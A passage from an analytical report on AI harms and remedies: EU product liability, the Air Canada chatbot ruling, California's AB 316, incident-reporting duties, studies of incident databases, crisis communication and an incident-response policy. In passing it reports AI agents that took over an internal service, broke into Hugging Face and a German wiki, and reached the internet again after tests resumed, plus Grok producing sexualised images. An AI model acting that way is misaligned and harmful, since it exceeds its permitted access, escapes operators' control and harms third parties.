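Under the development risk defence, a company can escape liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts must consider the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, whatever the company itself knew, so the defence does not help a company that overlooked a harm or ignored a warning. It covers only unforeseeable harms, and it defines them more narrowly than negligence law does, because reasonable care does not always include reading the latest research.

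A software maker can also lose the defence after the sale, because a product remains under its maker's control for as long as the maker can send updates. Suppose the company sells the oven in January 2027, and in June a university publishes a paper that reveals the fault. The defence might succeed if the fire happens in March, but the company should lose if it happens in September, even if none of its engineers has read the paper, because by then it could have discovered the fault and fixed it with an update.

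The wording leaves some room for argument because the relevant article refers to knowledge when the product went on sale "or" while the maker controlled it. A company might therefore claim that ignorance in January was enough. The preamble does not settle the point, since one passage mentions only the period of control, which favours the owner, but another repeats the article's "or".

The defence is harder to apply to AI that behaves in ways nobody expected. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Even if nobody could have discovered the particular behaviour, a court could decide that the defect is the general tendency of language models to act unexpectedly. Developers know about that tendency, so the company could have discovered the defect long before anyone was hurt. If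 courts accept that argument, the defence will seldom help AI developers.

A company also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a safety update within the company's control.

Member states can remove the development risk defence. They may keep existing rules that do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New rules may cover only specific types of product, and must be proportionate and serve a public interest. The state may have to wait six months for the Commission's opinion before adopting them.

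### What the injured person has to prove

The oven's owner must still prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the oven was defective. It also presumes a defect if the oven failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement, such as keeping the logs required by law, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

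If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can challenge each of these presumptions, so the directive stops short of the shift in the burden of proof that the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights recommended.

The company can't limit its liability in its terms of service. The owner normally has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. That starting point would help people like Wells Fargo's borrowers, who could not see the error in the bank's calculation, but the directive doesn't cover their kind of loss. The owner's right to sue usually ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

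### Air Canada's chatbot, and blaming the machine

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused a refund. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada argued that it had offered Moffatt a $200 coupon, which he said he had not accepted.

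A tribunal for small claims in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 a year later. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given misleading information and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. (He also seems to have added up the two fares wrongly, which cost Moffatt $10.)

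The decision is famous but has little legal weight, partly because, as Business Law Today points out, it did not come from a court. Rivers also held the airline liable for failing to take reasonable care, rather than imposing strict liability. Air Canada had given him no information about the nature of its chatbot, and an airline that could show thorough testing might have had a better defence. Still, Air Canada could have paid the C$650 in damages in February 2023, when its employee admitted the mistake.

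California has since banned the argument that Rivers rejected. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through a bill called AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which such a defence had succeeded, and cited Air Canada's attempt as a warning.

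Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that a California bill would stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) describes amendments made that September to clarify the point. The final law lets companies present evidence on what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether someone else was at fault. A company cannot argue that the AI acted by itself, but it can still argue that no careful company would have predicted what the AI did.

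The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It removes a bad excuse but does not make anyone liable for unforeseeable harm. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, the two sides can still dispute whether the break-in at Hugging Face was foreseeable.

### Duties to report an incident

Liability usually matters only once somebody has complained or sued. Reporting laws should alert the authorities much earlier, but the EU has delayed much of its reporting system. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit decisions.

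Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, kept its starting date of 2 August 2026 because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. The duty to report is therefore formally in force, but it probably has no practical effect yet because the postponed rules define which systems are high-risk.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers of the most powerful models.

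| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: report serious incidents with high-risk systems | Formally in force, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach |
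| EU AI Act: correct, withdraw or disable a high-risk system | Postponed to the same two dates | The provider has reason to think that the system breaks the Act | Immediately |
| EU AI Act: report serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Much the same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| California's SB 53: report critical safety incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 | For example, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
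| New York's RAISE Act: report safety incidents | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours |

For general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a reporting deadline of 15 days for a breach of fundamental rights and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's threshold for reporting is higher. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have counted as a reportable loss of control there because it injured nobody.

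The EU's two reporting duties are the only ones in the table that expressly cover fundamental rights, and regulators may interpret the one for high-risk systems narrowly. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), companies would report only breaches that interfere significantly with people's rights "on a large scale". A recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity would count, but one mistaken rejection probably would not. The Commission wanted to avoid large numbers of reports that require no action. That concern is fair, but a company may not know the scale of a breach until it has investigated. Wells Fargo's count, for example, kept growing for four years.

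Two other rules in the draft would help with problems in the earlier cases. A company can send an incomplete report first, so it could not justify a four-week delay by saying it wanted to give a full account, as OpenAI did in Australia. Until it notifies the authorities, it also may not investigate in ways that alter the system and could obscure the cause. In practice, it should save a copy of the faulty version and its logs, and notify the authority before installing a fix.

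According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a deployer must report in the developer's place if it cannot reach the developer, for instance because the developer hasn't answered within 24 hours. The authorities then have seven days to act.

When the postponed rules start, high-risk systems already on the market will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender could therefore use software from 2026 for years without having to report anything under Article 73.

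All the reporting duties in the table require companies to tell public authorities, but none requires them to tell the people they harmed. Since 2018, EU data protection law has required companies to tell people about leaks of personal data that put them at high risk, so a similar duty for AI harms is workable. The AI Act takes a step in this direction. According to the *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), its transparency rules, which include a duty to inform users of certain AI systems, have applied since 2 August 2026. Someone who knows that an AI system was involved at least has a reason to ask whether it made a mistake.

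### Does the law discourage repair?

A company that fixes a fault, apologises or offers money may fear that a court will treat this as a confession. US law gives some protection against that. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a later fix to prove negligence or a defect. If the oven company sends out an update the day after the fire, the owner can't use it to prove that the old software was dangerous. She can use it to show that a fix was possible, but only if the company denies that.

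State rules differ. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability. It reasoned that a mass producer will repair a dangerous product anyway, because leaving it unrepaired would bring more injuries and lawsuits. In the European Union, courts may consider a recall when judging whether a product was defective, but a recall creates no presumption of a defect, and releasing an update does not by itself show that the old version was defective.

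Many US courts will admit a company's internal report on the cause of an accident even when they exclude evidence of the repair that followed. Lawyers therefore have a reason to tell staff to write little down, or to run the investigation through the legal department so that its findings stay confidential. Either choice makes it harder for affected people and other companies to learn what went wrong.

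Whether an apology can be used as evidence of fault depends on where the case is heard. British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006 prevents courts from using an apology as proof of fault, even if it admits fault. California protects expressions of sympathy after an accident but not an accompanying admission of fault, and the US federal rules have no general protection for apologies. Sam Altman's letter to Tumbler Ridge, in which he regretted that OpenAI had not alerted the police, might therefore be usable as evidence in California but not in British Columbia.

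Offers of money are safer, because US courts generally do not admit an offer to settle a disputed claim as proof of liability. Insurance can be a bigger obstacle, because many policies forbid a company from admitting liability or promising payment without the insurer's consent.

The best evidence on whether staying silent about harm reduces legal claims comes from medicine. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about mistakes and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that the rate of new claims had fallen by about a third and the rate of lawsuits by about two thirds. Claims may have been falling across Michigan anyway, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. Some laws only prevent apologies from being used as evidence in court. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues found in 2019 that these laws did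 not reduce malpractice claims and may have increased lawsuits against some doctors. Patients who receive an apology but no offer of compensation may simply learn that they have a claim.

Lawyers' advice to say nothing until the company knows the facts is often right for the first few hours, but it is much weaker once the company knows what happened. Air Canada's employee admitted the chatbot's error, and this probably made little difference to the result because Moffatt had a screenshot.

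### Should companies pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen?

The European Union calls liability without fault, or strict liability, the "sole means of adequately addressing" how to share the risks of modern technology fairly. Suppose a million people each pay €100 a year for an AI home assistant, and an unforeseeable fault injures ten of them, at a cost of €200,000 each. Under negligence law, those ten people would bear the whole €2 million. Under strict liability, the company would have to compensate them, and could recover the money by charging each customer €2 more.

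Strict liability also influences decisions that courts rarely find negligent. A court can judge whether a company skipped a standard test, but it will seldom call a company negligent for releasing a new system to a million people instead of 10,000. Under strict liability, a company expects to pay for every injury, so it has a reason to start with the smaller release.

What people can foresee depends on how hard they look. This weakens the main objection to strict liability and to the UN's Principle 22, which is that nobody can prevent a harm they cannot foresee. A few AI companies have the best access to their own models. If none of them studies a danger, it may still count as undiscoverable under the directive, and all of them could then use the defence.

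Insurance is a more serious problem. Insurers set prices from past losses, and a new kind of AI failure has none. Software can also fail for every user at once. If the same fault injured 10,000 of the assistant's users in one night, the bill would be €2 billion, which is 20 times the company's yearly revenue and far more than a small price increase could cover.

Strict liability may also favour older and more dangerous methods. In many places, human drivers pay for a crash only if they were careless. If a driverless-car company must pay even when nobody was careless, its cars may cost more and spread more slowly, including where they would save lives. A company might also withdraw a medical chatbot that helps thousands of people because it occasionally gives harmful advice, and the people who lose its help cannot sue anyone.

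Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg held companies liable for defects in all kinds of products, even defects that no one could have discovered, and companies continued to sell there. This is limited evidence because both markets are small and most of the products were physical goods whose risks insurers understood.

The case for strict liability is strongest for physical injuries from commercial products, where the harm is clear and insurance is usually available. It is weaker for a chatbot's advice, because people disagree about what makes advice defective. Under any liability rule, a successful claim is worth little if the company has no money, and families suing Character.AI may face this problem. The directive allows but does not require states to create funds to compensate people injured by insolvent companies' products, and it does not require companies to carry insurance.

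## How the six cases compare with each other and with thousands of recorded incidents

The law gives companies much freedom in how they respond to an unforeseen harm, and the companies in the six cases responded very differently. The first table compares how quickly they acted. Except in the last cell, times are counted from the earliest known warning inside the company, or from the harm itself if no earlier warning is public.

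| Case | Who noticed first | Earliest known internal warning | Time until the harm stopped | Time until the company told affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Bank staff | Late 2013 | About four and a half years | Four to five years; more than seven for 741 borrowers |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Local activists | 2012, when activists began warning the company | Six years for the army's network of pages; other hate speech continues | No individual notice known; public admission after six years |
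| Cruise | Contractors monitoring the car | None known before the crash | Seconds for the woman; three weeks for the rest of the fleet | Not public; *Forbes* told the public after four days |
| Character.AI | Families | Not public | 21 months from Sewell Setzer's death to the end of open-ended chat for minors | No notice known |
| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI's software and reviewers | June 2025 | OpenAI did not prevent the shooting, almost eight months later | The press revealed the ban about ten days after the shooting |
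| AI agents | An OpenAI team saw forbidden messages; Hugging Face found the break-in | Late May 2026 | About two months | Same day for Hugging Face and four weeks for an Australian agency, counted from OpenAI's discovery |

Early warnings did not lead to quick responses. Facebook and Wells Fargo had years of notice and took years to act, while California took Cruise's cars off the road about three weeks after a crash that nobody is known to have expected. One reason may be that a crash has a date and an obvious victim, while a wrongly refused loan is hard to tell from a correctly refused one.

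The second table covers what each company did afterwards.

| Case | Remedy | Main changes | Outside check | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Apology, cheques and settlements | Two repairs to the software | Courts and the CFPB | The first repair failed; similar errors in the same years |
| Facebook in Myanmar | None; it refused to fund schools | More Burmese-speaking reviewers; a human rights policy | UN investigators; a consultancy it hired | Hate speech against the Rohingya still stays online |
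| Cruise | A reported $8 million to $12 million for the injured woman | New software; eleven employees left | Two firms it hired; regulators and prosecutors | None known before GM stopped funding the robotaxis |
| Character.AI | Confidential settlements with some families | No open-ended chat for minors | Judges and state attorneys general, but no trial | Testers still found harmful chats in 2025 |
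| Tumbler Ridge | Apology; no payment reported | Broader criteria for calling the police | Lawsuits still pending | Too early to tell |
| AI agents | Apology to Australia; no payment reported | Faster pauses; less access to live websites | METR and Redwood Research, on limited terms; a lawsuit by California | Agents reached the internet again a day after tests resumed |

No company handled every part of its response well. Wells Fargo paid thousands of people but took years to find them, while OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and has announced no payment.

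All six cases are here because they are well documented. Courts, whistle-blowers, journalists or hired investigators revealed records that companies normally keep private, and this seldom happens when the harm is small. Researchers have used databases of news reports to find out how companies usually respond.

### What followed 1,060 incidents

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) covers all 1,060 complete entries that the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public collection of AI incidents and controversies, had received before December 2024. The researchers read 200 entries closely, listed ten kinds of response and grouped them under four goals. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to search each incident's summary and linked articles for those responses.

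| Goal | Share of incidents | Responses it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 54% | Statements by those responsible (51%); public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution | 47% | Investigations (34%); lawsuits (17%) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fines, bans, dismissals and criminal charges (11%); compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 28% | Removals and recalls (11%); redesign (11%); new laws or policies (7%); discontinuation (4%) |

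An incident can appear in several rows. Two of the labels also sound more favorable than some of the responses they cover. "Acknowledgement" includes denials, such as Tesla's release of a car's logs to suggest that the driver had caused a crash. "Remedy" includes fines, which go to the state. Affected people received money or something else of value in only 65 incidents, and the AI companies provided it in 53 of those. The amounts varied widely. A Milan court ordered Google to pay €3,800 to an entrepreneur whose reputation its search suggestions had damaged, while a background-check company and its subsidiary paid $10.5 million to people affected by inaccurate checks.

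Affected people mostly appeared as plaintiffs. Users who had suffered harm sued in 84 incidents, and people who had never used the system sued in 27. Xiao and colleagues found almost no evidence that anyone had consulted affected people about what the remedy should be, although the UN expects companies to design complaint channels with the people who will use them.

The researchers checked the model's work on 200 incidents, 20 for each kind of response. It was right 87% of the time about whether a response had occurred and 79% of the time about who had acted. For compensation, it made four mistakes in 20. If all four were payments it had overlooked, it would have found only six of every ten real payments, and compensation would still be rare, with a true share of about 10% instead of 6%.

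News reports have gaps that better coding cannot fill. They favour dramatic cases and miss private settlements and quiet repairs. The data also end at a cut-off date. Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI is included, but she settled 13 months after the cut-off, so the study could not count the settlement as compensation.

The 6% is also easy to misread because many of the incidents gave nobody an obvious claim against an AI company. In one, police arrested a man for cyberstalking after he used AI tools to make fake nude images, and he was plainly the main person responsible. A fairer figure would be the share of people with a good claim who received something, but calculating it would mean judging each company's responsibility case by case. Still, companies settled with affected people in three of the six cases above, which suggests how unusual those cases are.

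### A larger study of news articles

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used 9,705 entries from three databases: AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. The OECD monitor supplied 72% of the entries. GPT-5-mini, a language model, read one article for each entry and listed the responses the article reported. It found no responses in 2,803 articles, some of which did not describe an AI incident. Dropping those entries, and nine more lost to a formatting error, left 6,893 to classify.

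The team began with a list of measures for reducing AI risks that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had compiled from 13 published frameworks. Much of what people did after an incident did not fit the list well, so the team added four categories. The most common was action by courts, police and regulators, which appeared in 34% to 45% of classified entries, depending on the database. Restrictions, such as OpenAI blocking ChatGPT in Italy after a regulator's order in 2023, appeared in 20% to 25%. Financial and market responses appeared in 13% to 16%. These included bans on sales as well as compensation, so the figure does not contradict the 6% that Xiao and colleagues found.

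The fourth new category, avoidance and denial, appeared in only 3% to 4% of entries. It covers companies that reject responsibility, refuse to act, delay or say nothing about a harm they know about. The true share is almost certainly higher, because news articles rarely report a company's silence. Some entries counted as denial are doubtful, including one based on an executive's reply to a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you."

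Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial leaves a harm unrepaired and also keeps information from the regulators and courts that could force a repair. Cruise's incomplete briefing had that effect in California.

The study counts reported responses and does not measure whether they worked. For example, it records that Character.AI said it had hired new safety staff after a lawsuit, but not whether those people achieved anything. The team used only one early article per entry, so the study would usually miss a settlement reached a year later. The same incident can also appear in all three databases.

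Even people found the responses difficult to sort. Two annotators independently labelled 300 entries and chose the same label for only 81, though the model agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other. Small differences between categories therefore mean little. Courts and regulators probably do appear in news coverage much more often than financial responses, but reporters favor lawsuits, so the coverage may not reflect how often each response occurs.

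### Deny, diminish or rebuild

Crisis communication theory covers what organisations say when something goes wrong and how the public reacts. The version developed by communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs sorts organisations' responses into three strategies. Suppose an AI-controlled oven switches itself on and burns its owner. The maker could deny responsibility by claiming that she must have turned it on, diminish the problem by calling the fault extremely rare, or rebuild trust by apologising and paying for her treatment. According to the theory, companies should be more accommodating the more responsible the public thinks they are.

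Most of the companies in the six cases combined these strategies, often using different ones for different audiences. Sam Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge, while OpenAI's lawyers denied that the company had any duty to warn the police. Wells Fargo sent its customers apologies and cheques but argued that its error had not clearly caused the foreclosures. Character.AI stressed that it offered entertainment and later settled without admitting liability.

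Facebook mainly played down its role by calling itself a neutral platform, though it also admitted it had done too little. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face break-in on a rare combination of events, then apologised to Australia for a different intrusion. Anthropic also played down its incidents, calling their impact minimal, but it notified the agencies concerned.

Cruise came closest to outright denial. It was right to blame the other driver for the first impact, but it also told reporters that its car had stopped immediately. Coombs warns in *State of Crisis Communication* that denial protects a company only if it has no responsibility, and that if its responsibility comes out later, the damage is worse than if it had never denied anything. Coombs, Holladay and Claeys argue in *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication* (2016) that research on denial needs to account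 for such later findings.

AI gives companies another way to avoid blame. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures and identified a strategy in which companies exploit uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions fits that description, though the tribunal rejected it.

The theory is a poor guide to what a company owes, because it measures success mainly by the company's reputation. Under the theory, managers should protect people from harm before thinking about the company's image. But after an accident, according to the theory, a full apology costs more than an excuse combined with concern and useful information, and does no more for the company's reputation. A company that followed this advice could offer very little to people harmed by a fault it had not foreseen, though it would still owe them a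 remedy under the UN's Principle 22.

### Warnings inside the company

In four of the six cases, company staff had a warning well before the harm ended. Wells Fargo staff knew about the faulty formula from late 2013, Facebook staff heard from activists, and OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble before both the shooting and the break-in.

Cruise is the exception, because no public evidence shows that anyone there had considered before the crash that a car might drive off with a person underneath it. Character.AI may be another exception, but what its staff knew is not public. There is also no sign that Anthropic's staff knew about the false murder tip when Claude sent it.

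The finding that companies had a warning in four of the six cases may still exaggerate how often this happens. The public usually learns of a warning only when somebody obtains internal records, and cases with such records are the ones that people can study in detail. The two incident studies cannot correct for this because they cover only what happened after an incident.

Large companies also receive many warnings that are not followed by serious harm. Suppose employees raise 500 concerns a year and five of them precede a serious harm. Those five look obvious afterwards, but at the time they may have looked much like the other 495. This is a fair defence for a manager who had one vague report among hundreds, but not for Wells Fargo, which had confirmed that its formula was wrong, or for the OpenAI staff who restarted a test after agents had taken over an internal service.

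### Who makes the harm public

Outsiders revealed most of what the public knows about these cases. Journalists reported that Cruise's car had dragged the woman, that OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. Activists and UN investigators exposed Facebook's failures, and Garcia's lawsuit drew attention to Character.AI's.

The data from Xiao and colleagues fit this pattern. Regulators and other government bodies investigated 220 of the incidents, the media 77 and AI companies 72. But a database built from news reports will contain few harms that a company found and fixed itself, so these figures probably overstate the role of outsiders.

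Wells Fargo is an exception to the pattern because it found its own error and disclosed it in a report to investors, though late and incompletely. Anthropic and OpenAI also came forward on their own to the Philadelphia police and the Australian agency. Outsiders still had some influence, because Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

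Companies might disclose more if they believed the research on the effects of disclosure. Coombs reports consistent experimental evidence that a company suffers less damage when it announces a crisis itself than when the news media do. When a company communicates often after a crisis, its share price and reputation fall more sharply at first but recover faster and more strongly. By that evidence, Cruise harmed itself when it decided not to correct its public statement.

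However, these experiments compare a company that confesses with one that someone else exposes, and a manager may hope that nobody will find out. Suppose confession would cost the company $1 million and exposure $3 million. If the chance of exposure is one in five, silence has an expected cost of only $600,000, and a manager who cares only about money will keep quiet. Confession becomes cheaper once the chance of exposure is above one in three. Journalists and regulators therefore encourage voluntary disclosure even at companies they never investigate, by making secrets harder to keep.

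### Changing the product and paying people

AI companies change their products more often than they pay people. In the data from Xiao and colleagues, companies redesigned a system in 109 incidents, removed content or recalled a product in 97, and provided compensation in 53. Facebook and OpenAI changed their rules or staffing, but neither has announced a payment to the people affected.

A company can change its product without identifying anyone it has harmed, and the change helps it keep its customers. To compensate the people it harmed, it has to find them and agree on a sum.

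News coverage could distort this comparison in either direction. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that engineering repairs often stay inside the company while settlements tend to reach the news, so product changes may be even more common than the data suggest. But some settlements are confidential, and others come too late for the databases. Both effects are hard to measure, but the data would have to be missing a great many payments for the result to reverse.

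Wells Fargo is the clearest exception. The bank had already paid $15 million to the 505 borrowers in the first settlement, according to *Hernandez et al v. Wells Fargo Bank* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020). The $18.5 million settlement brought the total to $33.5 million before lawyers' fees, about half of the $65 million their expert estimated they had lost. The often-cited $50 million estimate is their losses minus the bank's first payments. But even Wells Fargo tried to correct its formula about three years before it paid anyone.

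Cruise also paid the woman its car had dragged. She and the borrowers had suffered serious losses that a US court could value in money, and they could name the company responsible. The Rohingya refugees had lost far more, but US law protected Facebook from their claim. The operator of the German wiki had lost a few hours of work, which would be too little to justify a lawsuit.

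## What a company policy should contain

Many people harmed by AI systems, like the operator of the German wiki, cannot realistically sue, so any remedy they get depends on the company's own rules. A company should write those rules before anything goes wrong, and keep them short. Cruise's staff reportedly abandoned their emergency plan because it took too much manual work.

An invented case illustrates most of the steps. A supermarket chain buys software that scores job applicants, and its recruiters read only the top quarter of applications. In March the developer releases an update that treats a long gap between jobs as a sign that someone will soon quit. Scores fall for parents who stayed at home with small children and for people who have been seriously ill. In May a recruiter tells her manager that she is meeting hardly any mothers. In September a rejected applicant complains. By then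 the software has turned away 30,000 people, and nobody knows how many of them deserved an interview.

### Rating the harm and stopping the system

Engineers often rate incidents by technical measures, such as how many records leaked or how long a service was down. By those measures, there was no incident at the supermarket, because the software ran perfectly. According to Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a company should also consider whom an error affects and in what setting, since wrong medical advice is worse than a wrong answer in a quiz. A simple severity scale could have three levels.

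| Level | Harm to people | Example | Time allowed to stop or limit the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Death, serious injury, loss of a home, or other harm that nobody can undo | A chatbot encourages a child to hurt himself | One hour |
| Serious | Loss of work, income or privacy | Software rejects applicants because they were ill | One day |
| Limited | Small losses that the company can fully restore | A chatbot quotes the wrong fare | One week |

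Staff should rate a near miss by the harm it could have caused, and choose the higher severity level when unsure. Cruise, for example, first classed its crash as minor, and a contractor noticed blood on the road half an hour later.

The one-hour limit in the table comes from Microsoft, which wants staff to have at least one way to limit a system within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even before anyone knows the cause. They might block certain requests, add a filter or restrict who can use the system. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is stricter. The other two time limits are a matter of judgement.

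For each AI system, the policy should name a person with the authority to stop it, and a deputy. Neither should earn a bonus from the product's sales. In a blog post on AI incidents, Microsoft recommends putting one person in command, who doesn't have to be the best technical expert. *AI incident response plans*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggests asking staff in advance who can make the "no-go" decision. At Cruise, the leaders refused to pause the fleet. A chief executive who overrules a decision to stop a system should therefore have to send the board written reasons the same day.

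Stopping a system can also do harm. If the supermarket switched off its software without a replacement, applications would pile up and nobody would be hired. The supermarket could instead go back to February's version, or have recruiters read applications in the order they arrived. Staff need to practise using the fallback, and Microsoft recommends at least one exercise a year built around an AI failure.

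### Saving the records and telling people

Before engineers change anything, someone outside the product team should save a copy of the faulty version, the data it received, its decisions and the staff's messages about it. Without the old scores, the supermarket could not work out whom the update had harmed.

Microsoft warns that many AI systems keep few records, to protect users' privacy, which makes it hard to establish later what a user saw. A company has to decide in advance how to balance privacy against the need for records. The supermarket might store applications and scores for a year, let only a few people open them, and then delete them unless an investigation is under way.

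The company should then tell the affected people, even if it knows little. Microsoft advises responders to be explicit about what they know, what they suspect and what they are doing. The supermarket could tell applicants that its software may have wrongly marked down some of them since March, that it has gone back to the old version, and that anyone can ask a recruiter to read their application. It should also give a date for the next update.

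Early notices reach many people who were not harmed. If 1,200 of the 30,000 rejected applicants deserved an interview, 24 out of every 25 letters would go to someone who lost nothing. This matters little when the letter is about a job application, but more when it might frighten people, such as a letter about a possible error in a cancer test. A reasonable rule is to tell everyone within three days if they can do something to protect themselves, and otherwise to take up to a month to narrow the list of recipients. The supermarket could announce the fault publicly in the first week and write to individuals later.

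### What Microsoft and NIST leave out

Microsoft divides incident response into three stages. At the supermarket, staff would restore the old version of the software within the first hour. Over the next 24 hours they would check for related faults, such as lower scores for people who had worked part-time. In the following weeks they would retrain the software. Each stage ends with close monitoring, because one successful test proves little about a system whose answers vary.

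Microsoft calls this "staged remediation", by which it means repairing the software rather than providing a remedy for people. A company could follow all of Microsoft's advice, fix its software, and still not interview the 1,200 people who missed out.

The *AI RMF Core* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closer. It is part of a voluntary framework, now under revision, and calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risks and for staff to collect feedback from people outside the team that built a system. Two more of the framework's provisions, quoted in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, call for companies to have a mechanism for "appeal and override" and to tell affected communities about incidents. A note reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-4.3* mentions distributing repairs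 to everyone affected, but it means fixes for errors rather than redress for the people harmed.

An appeal could give one applicant a second chance, but these provisions do not settle who should look for the other applicants affected, what the company owes them or who pays. The omission probably comes from computer security, where the main victim of a break-in is usually the company itself. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, combines NIST's framework with NIST's guide to handling security incidents. None of its five phases, which run from preparation to "post-incident activity", is devoted to remedy. A company can use this guidance for the first few days but has to write its own section on remedy.

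### Finding people who do not know they were harmed

Rejected applicants never see their scores, so the supermarket has to look for those it wrongly rejected. It should start with a random sample to learn how large the problem is. Suppose recruiters reread 1,000 of the 30,000 rejected applications and find 40 that deserved an interview. That suggests about 1,200 in all, though because of sampling error the true number could be between roughly 850 and 1,600.

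The company then runs the old and new versions on all 30,000 applications and lists the people whose result changed. If the list has only 300 names, the sample shows that the search is missing most of the people affected. With this check, Wells Fargo might have learned much sooner that its count was too low.

People who never chose to use a system are harder to find. From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in areas with many Black and Asian residents. Staff followed innocent customers, searched them or accused them in front of their families. According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and discouraged staff from mentioning it, so customers who were searched could not have known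 the software was to blame.

In a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. It had to delete the photographs and any algorithms built from them, and tell other companies to do the same. If it uses such a system again, it must notify people when it adds them to its database or acts against them, and answer their complaints in writing.

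Deleting the algorithms was a strong measure because it took away what the company had gained from the pictures. But the FTC announced no compensation for the customers, and EPIC's *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* describes the duty to notify people as applying in the future. Someone searched by mistake in 2018 may never have received an explanation. Deletion can also destroy evidence, as with Character.AI's chats. Before deleting records, a company should use them to identify the people it wronged and give a copy to an independent custodian.

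### Images that deletion cannot undo

Deletion helps people even less once altered pictures of them are circulating. In late 2025 the social network X let users edit photographs with Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI. Strangers began asking Grok to undress people in pictures those people had posted. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The group examined a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images, so the figure for children rests on only about 100 pictures and could easily be a fifth too high or too low.

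X restricted the feature on 14 January 2026, though Grok's separate app reportedly kept producing sexualised images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that some were still online. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded a website for Muslim women, alleges in a lawsuit that Grok made images of her without her hijab and in lingerie. She also alleges that when she complained, X hid the images from her but left them visible to everyone else. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes her claims, which no court has tested. If they are true, X took away her access to the evidence while the images continued to harm her.

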